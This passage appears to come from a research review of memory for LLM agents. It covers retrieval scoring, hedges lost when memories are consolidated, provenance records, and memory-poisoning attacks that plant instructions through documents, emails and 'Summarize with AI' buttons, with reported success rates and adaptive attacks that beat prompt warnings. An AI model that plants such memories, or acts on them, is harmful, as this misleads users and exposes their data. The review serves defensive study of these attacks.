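Lupascu and Lupascu say that their selection method is guaranteed to reach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible total score. The figure comes from a well-known theorem about greedy algorithms, which build a set by adding one item at a time:

$$f(S_{\text{greedy}}) \ge \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) f(S_{\text{best}})$$

Here $f$ is the total value of a set of items. The theorem assumes that the only limit is on the number of items. The total must start at zero and never fall when an item is added, and each item must add no more to a larger set than to a smaller one. At each step, the algorithm must add the item that raises the total most. ElephantBroker's method doesn't meet these conditions, and it is easy to construct cases where it falls far below 63%.

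Notes differ in length, so one long note can push out many short ones. The personal-assistant profile, for example, has an 8,000-token budget and gives the penalty for token use a weight of 0.3. With the whole budget free, an 8,000-token report that scores 2.0 before the penalty would score 1.7 after it. Ten unrelated 800-token notes that score 1.6 each before the penalty would score 1.57 each when the software first sorts the list. ElephantBroker would pick the report, which fills the budget. The ten notes together would have scored about 15.1, even with the penalty growing as the budget filled, so the report's score is only about 11% of that total. Such a large loss should be rare in practice, because most stored facts are a sentence or two.

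Penalties can also make the total fall when a note is added. Suppose an old note saying "takes no regular medicines" scores 0.85, and three notes that contradict it score 0.80 each: "takes warfarin", "has monthly clotting tests" and "attends the anticoagulation clinic". A recorded contradiction costs 0.9. Once the old note is in, each of the others falls to −0.10 and stays out. Ignoring token costs, ElephantBroker ends up with 0.85 when it could have had 2.40, or about 35%. (If the old note had scored 1.00 and the others 0.95 each, all four would have gone in, despite the contradictions.)

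Finally, ElephantBroker sorts the list once instead of looking for the best addition at each step. In the earlier example, suppose the warfarin note has no tag and scores 0.96, and the two headache notes have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. After the software selects the first headache note, the penalty for repetition cuts the ibuprofen note's score from 1.40 to 0.86. A true greedy algorithm would then choose the warfarin note. ElephantBroker reaches the ibuprofen note first in its sorted list and gives it the last open place because its score is still above zero.

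The 63% figure therefore doesn't apply. Even if it did, it would apply only to the total score. When that score undervalues the warfarin note, the highest-scoring selection can also leave the note out.

### Other ways to find the note

An agent can't rank notes by their relevance to a goal unless it knows what the goal is. *ATOD* (Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) keeps goals in a separate database alongside a vector store. After each message, a language model extracts any goals, matches them with existing ones and records whether each is open, pending, completed, failed or abandoned. It also records which goals depend on others, such as a dinner booking that has to wait for a flight's arrival time. An unfinished goal stays open if the user breaks off to ask about something else, such as the weather.

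Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 synthetic dialogues, using the same language model and embedding model for every memory system. They measured goal detection with F1, which combines the share of real goals a system found with the share of its finds that were correct. They also measured how often each system gave the right status for the goals it found.

| System | Medium: F1 | Medium: status | Complex: F1 | Complex: status |
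|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal database and vector store | 91.9 | 92.3 | 86.5 | 84.3 |
| Plain vector retrieval | 85.6 | 94.9 | 87.1 | 77.8 |
| Rolling summary | 93.8 | 89.5 | 89.1 | 70.0 |

The goal database helped most with the status of goals in complex dialogues, where it scored 6.5 points higher than plain vector retrieval. It was slightly worse at finding those goals. The test didn't measure whether an agent completed its tasks, and an agent can know that the headache goal is open without knowing that warfarin matters to it.

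*WISE* (Cheng and Chen, 2026) instead records what things are useful for. Its agent plays Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a large world and gather resources. When the agent sees a cow, it uses a model that reads both images and text to link "cow" to "beef" with the label "can obtain". If the task later becomes "obtain beef", the agent can look up where it saw a cow, even though cows and beef look different. It can also change its plans if it sees a cow while collecting wood.

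These links avoid the main weakness of goal tags because they describe the object rather than the current goal. An agent could link warfarin to ibuprofen with the label "interacts with" in January, months before anyone needs a painkiller for a headache. But it would need a reliable source for such links, and warfarin interacts with many drugs. The problem is less serious in Minecraft because its rules are fixed and missing a cow only delays the agent.

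Cheng and Chen compared WISE with MrSteve, an agent that searches its memories by visual similarity. On tasks in a set order, WISE's success rate was 30% higher and it needed 26% less time. On tasks that it could reorder, its success rate was 44% higher and it needed 43% less time. WISE also explores and schedules differently from MrSteve, but removing the links alone clearly reduced its performance.

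A language model can also judge relevance when the question arrives and the goal is known. *PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) does this for web agents that use a person's browsing history. It first picks a broad set of notes by cosine similarity, then uses a language model to score each one for relevance, timing and usefulness to the task. A model that knows about drug interactions could move the warfarin note to the top if the first search returned it.

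In one test, the agent had to apply a preference that the user hadn't stated, as in "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy." On tasks involving a single website, it beat the better of two rival memory systems by 5 to 33 points, depending on which of six models it used. But the rivals store general procedures and lose many personal details, so much of the gain may come from what the agent's memory stores. The main ablation removes types of memory but keeps the scoring step, so it doesn't show how much that step adds.

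To help agents find causes, Du suggests recording a "causal parent" with each new note, meaning the earlier note or event that probably led to it. A search could then follow these links as well as look for similar text. If a user gives up coffee on Monday and reports a headache on Tuesday, the agent could link the headache note to the coffee note. But the agent has to find the coffee note before it can link to it, and its guess about the cause may be wrong. In March 2026, Du described this kind of retrieval as largely unexplored and reported no test of it.

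The simplest option may be to improve the search query. Du notes that a model can rewrite the user's message before searching, or send several searches at once. An agent that searches for "medicines this user takes" before recommending a drug should find the warfarin note even in a plain vector store. This works only if the model generates such a query, but it needs no tags, links or weights.

### When similar tasks are the relevant ones

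Retrieval by similarity works much better when an agent keeps doing the same kinds of task. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested agents on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. One version retrieved up to five past attempts at similar tasks, each with a record of whether it had succeeded. It beat an agent with no memory in all nine combinations of three benchmarks and three models. Its success rate averaged about 54%, compared with 41% without memory.

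These tasks suit similarity search because the past attempts that most resemble the current task are usually the useful ones. If an agent once failed to heat a tomato because it hadn't picked it up, that attempt resembles the task of heating an egg and also shows which mistake to avoid. The headache question doesn't suit similarity search because the note that matters is about another subject.

In the paper, agents that retrieved general rules drawn from their attempts did worse than agents that retrieved the raw attempts in seven of the nine combinations, and averaged 49%. Agents that stored both also averaged 49%. The best version, which averaged 60%, stored only the raw attempts. For each new task, it either used them directly or had a model write new advice from them, then discarded the advice. In four direct comparisons, discarding the advice beat saving it by 3 to 28 points.

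Wang and colleagues suggest that a mistaken rule leads to bad attempts, and that the model then derives the same mistake from those attempts. Their evidence for this cycle is only a correlation. But the four comparisons suggest that it is better to interpret past experience once the task is known, which is also the main argument against tagging notes for goals in advance. This evidence applies to tags only indirectly, since a tag is much simpler than a page of advice.

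None of these experiments tests the effect of adding only a goal term to an ordinary similarity search. WISE comes closest, but it shows the value of links in a game, and ElephantBroker reports only software tests. A direct test for a medical assistant would save facts like "takes warfarin" during unrelated conversations, fill the store with other notes, and then ask about headaches. It would count how often the assistant recommended ibuprofen with the goal term on and off, and compare both rates with that of an assistant that looks up the user's medicines first.

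## How unverified remarks become trusted facts

A note can mislead an agent even when the search returns it at the right moment. Suppose a user said in January, "I think my doctor put me on warfarin, or something like it," and the memory system stored "takes warfarin". By June, the agent can't tell that note from one copied out of a prescription. If the user was actually put on a different drug, the agent will check interactions for the wrong one and see no reason to ask.

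Consolidation makes this likely because it is meant to shorten records. Phrases such as "I think" and "last I heard" rarely contain the answer to a later question, so a developer who wants short records has little reason to keep them.

### From a remark to a record

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave memory products casual remarks about a fictional employee called Alice and looked at what they stored. In one message, a user complains that the coffee machine is broken and adds that "Alice made admin last Friday." (An admin has access to more of a company's files than most staff.) Mem0 stored the remark as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026."

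The record no longer shows who made the claim or that it came up in passing. Mem0 also replaced "last Friday" with a calendar date. That is usually helpful, because "last Friday" becomes unclear as time passes, but here the exact date makes office chat look like a formal personnel record.

Kwon compared two stores that consolidate, Mem0 and LangMem (a memory library from the software company LangChain), with a plain vector store that saved each message word for word. Kwon called a record "laundered" if it asserted Alice's clearance without indicating who had said so. Mem0 and LangMem laundered every planted remark, and the word-for-word store laundered none.

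These rates are weaker evidence than they look. The word-for-word store could not fail, because it puts "user:" in front of every message and the scoring counts that label as a sign of who said it. The remarks were also casual rather than doubtful, so Mem0 had no hedge to remove from a message like "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday". The test therefore shows that consolidation drops the speaker, but not whether it also drops expressions of doubt.

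Kwon's smaller test of Zep, the graph product built on Graphiti, is better evidence of how a memory system handles doubt. The test used twelve invented people. When a message described someone as "probably an admin", Zep never stored it as a plain fact. But when a message said "rumor has it" that someone had been promoted, Zep stored the promotion as a plain fact for 11 of the 12. It also dropped the speaker from all 12 claims that were attributed to one. Zep keeps the original message too, so an agent could in principle go back and check it.

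The follow-up paper *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) cites an earlier count of memory records, in which 55% of those drawn from conversational hearsay had lost their doubt or their source, compared with 7% of those drawn from business email. Kwon then tested whether the format of a hedge affects whether it survives. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two versions, one with the doubt in brackets, as in "(unconfirmed)", and one with the doubt in a labelled certainty field. A model had to compress eight notes into a total of 25 words, or 12 in a harder version.

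Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt for 30% of the labelled claims and 14% of the bracketed ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it for 56% and 41%. Making the bracketed remark longer didn't help. Some failures were harmless because the model dropped the whole claim. But at 25 words, Haiku stored 28% of the bracketed claims as plain fact, compared with 11% of the labelled ones.

Few real systems compress eight notes into 25 words. When Kwon allowed more room in an earlier round with ten claims, the strongest model preserved every hedge in both formats. So a capable model can keep the hedges, and much depends on what the developer asks it to do.

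Searching the store won't alert the agent to the doubt either. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon used the embedding model from the Mem0 test to compare different wordings with "Alice's clearance is admin". A confident paraphrase had a cosine similarity of 0.90, while versions with "probably", "reportedly" and "rumor has it" scored 0.91, 0.92 and 0.87. Even a denial that Alice was an admin scored 0.78. A similarity search would therefore rank a rumor about as high as a confirmed fact, and the agent would have only the wording to tell them apart.

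### What agents do with a confident record

To see how agents use such records, Kwon built an access-control task. The agent must grant each request to open a file, deny it or escalate it to a person. The four clearance levels are viewer, editor, admin and owner. Alice is a viewer, but the agent's only information about her is a false memory that she is an admin.

Kwon put the false claim to five models in different wordings, with 72 decisions for each. The table gives the share of all requests that each model wrongly granted. The maximum is effectively 81%, because a viewer may already make some of the other requests and even an admin may not make the rest.

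| Wording of the false memory | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement that Alice is an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Same statement, credited to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Same statement, falsely credited to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
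| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Kwon concludes that agents act on how confidently a note is worded and ignore its source. This is hardly surprising for the forged "system of record", since the agent had no way to check the label and a person reading the same note would probably have believed it too. The row credited to a user is more worrying, because its label correctly showed that the claim was only something a user had said, yet it made almost no difference to four of the five models.

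Kwon also reversed the test for three of the models, so that Alice really was an admin but was recorded in memory as a viewer. When the false memory was worded confidently, all three denied every legitimate request, which shows that they weren't simply inclined to say yes.

Some hedges worked much worse than others. "Reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models. GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned the word as a reason for caution in their written reasoning. Sonnet raised the problem in 18 of the 19 requests it granted. Newer models may do better, since GPT-5.4 wrongly granted 5% of requests across three hearsay wordings, compared with 27% to 54% for the five models in the table.

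In a second task, the agent approved or denied expenses based on a memory that overstated the remaining budget. Every model wrongly approved the same 38% of requests whether the figure was plain, attributed or forged. Adding "probably" helped much less than it had with Alice. Sonnet still wrongly approved 33%, perhaps because "probably around" is a reasonable way to state a best estimate. Only a note that nobody had ever reconciled the figure brought wrong approvals down to 5% or less on all five models.

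*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, distinguishes information that influences a decision from information that supports it. The false record about Alice influenced every wrong grant but supported none of them. A log that shows only which notes the agent read would not show this difference.

### When nobody lied

Kwon's most useful test doesn't require an attacker. In several constructed sessions, someone mentions early on that Alice is an admin, and the conversation then moves to unrelated matters. Alice had been promoted to admin but has since gone back to being a viewer. Half the sessions include that correction, while in the rest it was made somewhere the agent never saw.

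Sonnet 4.6 then decided 16 requests for each store and condition, four for each of four sessions. When the session included the correction, Mem0 and LangMem both updated their records, and the agent made no wrong grants. Without the correction, both stores still recorded Alice as an admin, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 (0.69) and 12 of 16 with LangMem (0.75). A difference of one request is too small to rank the two products.

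The agent never saw the correction, so better wording could only have given it a reason to check. Mem0's record included the approximate date of the promotion, so Kwon's claim that the stored fact carries no trace of its age isn't quite right for Mem0. LangMem's record was worse in this respect because it placed the promotion "last week", which becomes false as soon as the week is over.

Repeated consolidation can also corrupt correct memories. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested agents that kept condensing their past work into written lessons. One test used 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved without memory. Its accuracy on them fell sharply as it kept rewriting its lessons, even though it had the correct solutions at every step. On other tasks, memory sometimes helped for a while before performance fell, in some cases below that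 of an agent with no memory.

### Labels, distrust and a second source

The obvious remedy is to mark doubtful records as unverified. Kwon planted a false promotion through Mem0 and had the five models decide Alice's requests. Without a label, all five wrongly granted 72% of the requests, again the maximum for that set. With an "unverified" label, wrong grants fell to between 28% and 52%. In a separate test, Kwon wrote the false clearance directly into the prompt. There, the label cut Sonnet's wrong grants from 77% to 18% but had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen.

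The label also makes some models escalate needlessly when the memory is right. Kwon repeated the access task with Alice's true clearance in memory, so the agent should have decided without escalating. With the label, Haiku escalated 74% of these requests and Sonnet 42%, while Qwen escalated none.

A stronger version told the agent that the memory was unreliable and not to trust it. Wrong grants fell to zero on all five models, but every model then escalated every request, even when the memory was correct. This was almost inevitable, because the wording told the agent to escalate whenever a decision depended on the memory, and in these tasks every decision did. The setting is safe for an agent that can wait for a person, but it removes the benefit of having the memory.

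When the store kept the original message word for word without a label, Sonnet made no wrong grants, but the other four models still wrongly granted 72%. Adding the label brought three of those four down to 6% or less and left Qwen at 72%. The original wording and the label therefore worked much better together than either did alone, though not for every model.

Kwon also changed the instructions for extracting facts, telling the model to keep any hedge and "never upgrade a tentative claim into a settled fact". Wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and escalations rose from 35% to 70%. Confident, authoritative statements were still recorded in confident wording, so the agent could act on them without asking. This small change is sensible for any system that consolidates memory.

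The models did best when they had a second source. Kwon gave three of them a staff directory that listed Alice as a viewer, and all three then made the right decision every time, without escalating anything. Even without a warning about the memory, the agents followed the directory when it contradicted the memory.

But Kwon designed the directory to be correct, and the prompt described it as authoritative. A stale directory could mislead the agent just as the memory did. An agent with a reliable directory also hardly needs to remember Alice's clearance. The practical advice is therefore to look up a consequential fact where someone maintains it, and to use memory for facts that no maintained source records.

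All these scenarios were small and built by hand. Kwon ran the models at a setting that makes their answers nearly repeatable, so the percentages describe these particular requests and don't estimate how often agents make mistakes in real offices. Most of the models were also old by late 2026. The results are good evidence that the failure can happen and that one simple label won't reliably prevent it.

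### Planting a memory on purpose

Preserving hedges during consolidation can't stop an attacker who states a lie confidently from the start. Kwon tried four forged authorities, including an IT check and a security audit, and each led all five models to the same high rate of wrong grants.

Memory poisoning means putting false or hostile content into an agent's stored memory. It extends prompt injection, in which text in a web page, email or document contains instructions that a model follows as if they came from its user. According to David Kasabji of the security company Conscia, quoted in O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026), the effect of prompt injection usually ends with the conversation, but a planted memory can return weeks later in a conversation that the attacker has no part in.

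*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026), a benchmark for such attacks, gives the example of an email that misstates where a user wants invoices sent. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the claim as a preference could leak every later invoice too, long after the email has left its context.

The planted text survives because most systems don't record where it came from. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when an agent summarizes a long session. The user's messages, web pages and tool results share the same context, and the model typically isn't told to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones when it writes the summary. The agent later treats the summary as something it already knows. Dash and colleagues write that current systems have no robust way to track the origin of stored entries.

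The agent can also reinforce a planted instruction by acting on it and saving a record of what it did. The second entry then seems to confirm the first, much as one misreading of Maria's notes could produce three records that agree. In A-MEM, a system of linked notes, Yang and colleagues found at least one such entry in about 40% of the sessions that retrieved planted content, and it would have remained even if the original had been deleted.

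### How often it works

For a planted memory to change what an agent does, the system has to write it, retrieve it later and then use it:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

A vertical bar means "given that". Published success rates vary widely, partly because they measure different parts of this product. Dash and colleagues report an average success rate of 50% for two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, but they count an attack as successful once the false content is in the store.

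Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured the three steps separately. They placed planted text in realistic documents and later tested the assistants in new conversations. These are their results for false preferences and beliefs about the user, when the assistant itself decided what to remember:

| Step | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Written to memory | 99.8% | 64.2% |
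| Retrieved for a related question | 92% | 91% |
| Used, once retrieved for a related question | 54% | 69% |
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 6% | 6% |
| Used, once retrieved for an unrelated question | 0% | 2% |

Multiplying the first three rows gives about 50% for GPT-5.5 and 40% for Sonnet 4.6. For unrelated questions, the product is close to zero. In this test, a separate language model chose which memories to retrieve, and it rarely picked a planted memory for a question on another subject. When the subject matched, it picked the memory almost every time.

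The high rates depend on the quality of the attack. Pulipaka and colleagues refined their text with an automated search. A simpler attack got its content into GPT-5.5's memory only 4% of the time and never into Sonnet's, although it still succeeded 79% of the time with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Sonnet was also much harder to poison with memories meant to trigger actions, which even the refined text produced in only 6.5% of attempts.

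The planted memory also appeared in the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, in 24 of 25 attempts with each. But these attempts were chosen from attacks that had already succeeded in the main test, so the results show that the problem exists in real products but don't measure how common it is.

Warnings in the assistant's instructions helped, but some became less effective when the attacker adapted. One optimized set of warnings cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored false preferences from 95% to 6%. After the researchers refined the attack against those warnings, the rate rose to 65%. With the same warnings, the rate stayed at zero for Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

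Many tests also start with an empty memory, which favors the attacker. An influential 2025 attack called MINJA got false records into memory more than 95% of the time and changed the agent's behavior more than 70% of the time. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, call those conditions idealized. They tried the attack on an agent that looks up hospital records and uses one memory for all staff. They aimed to make it return one patient's data when asked about another.

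With an empty memory, the attack worked on GPT-4o-mini 62% of the time. When the memory already held six genuine records, two of them about the same patient, the success rate fell to about 7%. On a small Llama model, it fell from 53% to zero. The genuine records matched the question more closely than the false ones and took their places in the search results. The test used only one pair of patients and one question, so the exact figures mean little, but a drop is plausible for any top-k search.

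*MemoryDojo* provides similar evidence on a larger scale. Yang and colleagues planted one text in the first session and followed its effect through later tasks in five memory systems. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the text changed the agent's behavior in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the system, and in up to 46% when the researchers tailored the text to each system. When they first filled the store with about 50 ordinary sessions, the range was 0% to 5%. The full stores don't account for the whole drop, because that test also mixed tasks from several areas, which by itself makes a planted memory less relevant.

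Even a low rate per task can add up over a run. In Memora, the worst affected system in the test with full stores, the planted text influenced only 5% of later tasks but at least one task in 45% of runs. For a hospital or a law firm, the chance of at least one bad action may matter more than the average rate per task.

The type of store affected which step failed. Mem0 wrote the planted text only 61% of the time, compared with at least 98% for the other four systems, probably because its model dropped some of it when summarizing. Graphiti stored nearly all of it but returned it in only a third of later tasks. These failures don't count as defenses, because both systems can lose useful facts in the same way.

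### What has happened outside laboratories

The best evidence of real attempts comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were putting hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and to either remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

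Microsoft checked links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, not criminal groups, and they spanned more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. One sold security products. Free tools make the buttons easy to add, and their makers advertise the buttons as a way to get into an AI system's memory.

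Microsoft counted attempts to alter assistants' memories, whether or not they succeeded. It found that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviors reported earlier no longer worked in its own Copilot. Its examples of harm, such as a business that loses its reserves after biased investment advice, are hypothetical. In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, Schneier (2026) compares the practice to search-engine optimization and expects it to become "big business". That seems a fair guess, since the buttons cost almost nothing and a company needs only a few of them to work.

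More serious attacks on memory are known mainly from researchers' demonstrations. Cisco found that a routine step in setting up a software project could let hostile code alter the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and so influence later sessions and other projects. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, the instructions the model trusts most. This account comes from *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a post by a Cisco researcher who helps lead work on this risk. It was published by OWASP, a nonprofit known for its widely used lists of software weaknesses, whose top ten for AI agents includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" (ASI06).

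The security company Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, the type of source, a risk score and whether the user has confirmed it, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. The user would have to approve new memories that contradict old ones. The summary buttons could defeat a simple version of this, because they put words from the company behind the button into the user's own message box. The system would then record the user as the source. To trace the claim back to that company, it would also have to record which link opened the conversation.

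## What a provenance record contains

A provenance record needs more than one field, because a label reading "source: user" would not identify the company behind a summary button. For each stored fact, the record should show who said it, when, on what evidence, how it became a note, and which earlier note it replaced.

In a flat store, the January remark about warfarin becomes "takes warfarin". The table below compares that note with one that includes its provenance. The dates and message numbers are invented.

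| Question | Flat note | Note with provenance |
|---|---|---|
| What is the fact? | Takes warfarin | Takes warfarin |
| Who said it? | – | The user, in chat |
| When? | – | 14 January 2026 |
| On what evidence? | – | Message 212: "I think my doctor put me on warfarin, or something like it" |
| By what process did it become a note? | – | A language model shortened the message at the end of the session |
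| What did it replace? | – | "Takes no regular medicines", saved on 3 November 2025 |
| Has anyone checked it? | – | No |

The last row is the note's verification status. It isn't strictly part of the fact's history, but it belongs in the record because the agent needs it to judge how far to rely on the rest. An agent that reads the fuller note in June can see that the drug's name is a guess and ask the user to read it off the box.

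If the evidence field holds only a pointer to message 212, the evidence is lost when the user deletes that chat. Copying the sentence into the record preserves the evidence, but then deleting the chat no longer deletes the remark.

In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues recommend similar fields for every memory an agent writes, plus a confidence score. They also recommend separating raw observations from extracted facts, inferences and revisions in the store. Message 212 is a raw observation, and "takes warfarin" is a fact that a model extracted from it. "Should avoid ibuprofen" would be an inference, which needs a derivation link to the warfarin note.

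The vocabulary for such records is older than AI agents. *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the web standards consortium W3C, describes provenance using entities, activities and agents. Entities are things such as messages and notes. Activities are events that use or produce entities, such as summarizing a chat. Agents are the people, organizations or software that bear responsibility, so the user counts as an agent too. Named links connect these items. For example, the summarizing used message 212 and generated the note, and the note derives from the message. A revision is a derivation that produces a new version of something.

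Using something doesn't always make it a source. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes a paint but never applies it, so the finished painting doesn't derive from that paint. A model that writes a note may have forty messages in its context and draw on only one. Software can log all forty, but a person or program has to judge which one mattered, and the W3C standard doesn't specify how.

### Sources that work together and sources that stand alone

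A list of sources also leaves out how they combine. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) worked on this problem for databases in *Why and Where*, which distinguishes two kinds of provenance for a query result. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether the result exists, and where-provenance is the place a value was copied from.

Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain the difference with a small travel database. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query asks for every agency that offers boat tours, along with its phone number. The results include BayTours, which has boat tours to Santa Cruz and Monterey. The where-provenance of its phone number is one cell in the agency table. The why-provenance of the whole result is two sets of rows: the agency's row with the Santa Cruz tour, or the agency's row with the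 Monterey tour. Either set is enough, so BayTours could cancel one tour and still appear. (Where-provenance is now a working feature of an extension for PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Its guide, *Where-Provenance*, describes a mode that highlights the source cells when a user hovers over a result.)

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, turned this idea into algebra. Their method gives each source a letter, multiplies sources that a result needs together and adds those that are alternatives. Suppose a clinic's assistant has stored "this dose is safe for Maria". The claim rests on her weight ($w$) and a kidney test ($k$) together, or on a pharmacist's sign-off ($p$) alone:

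$$w \cdot k + p$$

Software can store this expression once and fill in values later. For trust scores between 0 and 1, Tannen (2017), in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, multiplies the scores of sources used together and takes the highest score among the alternatives. If the weight scores 0.9, the kidney test 0.8 and the sign-off 0.6, the claim scores

$$\max(0.9 \times 0.8,\; 0.6) = \max(0.72,\; 0.6) = 0.72$$

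If the laboratory retracts the kidney test, $k$ becomes 0. The first route then scores 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the claim scores 0.6 based on the pharmacist's word. A plain list of the three sources wouldn't show whether to keep the claim after the retraction.

The same expression can answer other questions if the software changes what multiplying and adding mean. Tannen does this for access rights, and dates work in the same way:

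| Question | For sources used together | For alternatives | Weight | Kidney test | Sign-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far to trust the claim? | Multiply | Take the higher | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Who may see it? | Take the stricter rule | Take the looser rule | All clinicians | Treating team | All clinicians | All clinicians |
| How recent is its evidence? | Take the older date | Take the newer date | 2 March | 10 January | 14 March | 14 March |

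These results can come from different routes. The score of 0.72 comes from the weight and the kidney test, but the date of 14 March comes from the sign-off. An assistant that displayed "trust 0.72, evidence from 14 March" would wrongly imply that a single route had both.

Green and colleagues proved that filling in values in the stored expression gives the same answer as rerunning the query with those values, as long as the values and the two operations form a commutative semiring, meaning that the operations obey a few familiar laws of arithmetic. The proof covers queries that select, join and merge rows, but not queries that depend on something being absent. In 2017, Tannen wrote that it was still unclear how to track negative information. This gap matters in medicine, where a dose is often safe partly because the patient takes no interacting drug.

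The score also isn't a probability. If the three sources were independent and their scores were probabilities, the chance that at least one route held would be 1 − (0.28 × 0.4), or about 89%. Taking the maximum is more cautious and avoids counting the same evidence twice, but it can't reveal a link the expression leaves out. If the pharmacist relied on the same kidney test before signing, the correct expression is $w \cdot k + k \cdot p$, which also scores 0.72. If the laboratory then retracts the test, the corrected expression gives zero, while the original gives 0.6.

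### Beliefs with reasons attached

AI researchers reached a similar design from a different starting point. In 1979, Doyle developed a reason maintenance system, also known as a truth maintenance system. It records the reasons for each conclusion a program draws and uses them to trace the consequences when something changes. Such systems mark every statement as believed or not believed and keep the believed statements consistent with each other.

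de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, dropped the demand for consistency. This version labels each statement with every set of assumptions under which it holds. The label for Maria's dose would be {weight, kidney test} and {sign-off}, the same two sets that why-provenance gives.

This makes contradictions easier to handle. Suppose a referral letter gives Maria's weight as 80 kg and the ward's scale gives 62 kg. An older system would have to discard one of them. De Kleer's system would instead record the pair as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that can't all be true. It would discard any conclusion that needs both weights, but keep a dose based on 80 kg and a dose based on 62 kg, each labelled with the weight used. Facts that don't involve her weight would be unaffected. An earlier program of de Kleer's searched for faults in electronic circuits. It assumed that each component worked,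 and used contradictions to narrow down which one had failed. Contradictory entries in a medical record can help find a bad source in much the same way.

### When a language model writes the record

These methods assume that the program that produces a result also records how it did so, following exact rules, and has access to all the data. An agent's memory rarely meets these conditions.

A language model has no such rules for its conclusions. De Kleer required the reasoning program to report its decisions to the program that kept the records. A language model can go from "kidney test normal" to "dose is safe" without a separate step that software could log. The system can prompt the model afterwards to list what it relied on, but that list is also generated text. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a memory it never mentions.

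They therefore recommend recording how each link came about. Software can log that the agent opened a note, and anyone can check the log. A person or another model can judge afterwards whether the note supports the claim. The weakest links are those the agent declares itself, such as citations in its answer.

Even a model that lists the right sources can combine them wrongly. If it records the dose as $w + k + p$, treating all three as alternatives, the claim still scores 0.9 after the laboratory retracts the kidney test. Weight alone then appears to prove that the dose is safe. If it records $w \cdot k \cdot p$, treating all three as required, the claim scores 0.43 and falls to zero after the retraction, although the pharmacist's sign-off still supports it.

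The agent also sees only part of the store. A database query runs over every row, but an agent usually reads the ten or so notes that a search returns. It may read "this dose is safe" and miss the note retracting the kidney test. It can't tell from ten notes whether any of the other nine hundred contradict them. When writing, it can likewise link a conclusion only to the notes it has in front of it. If the kidney test reached the agent through an earlier summary, the link will probably lead to the summary rather than the test.

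In Zhu and Wu's system, Agent Zero Memory, each stored item has an origin, a fixed creation time and a pointer to its evidence. The answering model may cite only items it has opened, and it must decline to answer if they don't support every claim. Zhu and Wu write that this rule makes fabrication "structurally excluded", but that is an overstatement. Software can stop the model from citing items it hasn't opened, but whether an item supports a claim is still a judgment. For example, a model can open the January message, cite it correctly and still report that Maria definitely takes warfarin.

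A more reliable option is to have fixed code write the record instead of the model. *CivicBench* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory built this way for agents that analyze city data, such as complaints and rainfall. The code converts each tool result into a typed statement and attaches the file, field, place, period and step it came from. It merges two statements only if they cover the same thing for the same place and period, so a rainfall figure for the whole city can't replace one for a district. In a comparison on 400 tasks, average scores were clearly higher with the memory than without it for eight of the nine models, and the result for the ninth was inconclusive. The comparison tested the whole memory, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the provenance fields. The method also depends on structured input. Code can copy the patient number, unit and date from a laboratory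 result, but it has no field for a qualifier such as "or something like it".

### What current systems keep

Existing memory systems differ most in what they do with the old version when a fact changes. The table draws on a comparison by Zhu and Wu, who work for the company behind Agent Zero and are describing their competitors.

| System | When a fact changes | Route back to the source |
|---|---|---|
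| MemGPT | Adds to a raw log | The log itself |
| Mem0 (2025 version) | Overwrites or deletes the old fact | Lost on update |
| Memobase | Overwrites the old value | None, because it deletes processed messages |
| Supermemory | Adds a link that a model infers | The source passage |
| Zep | Marks the old fact as no longer valid | A link to the original conversation |
| ByteRover | Logs the change with a reason | A record for each entry |
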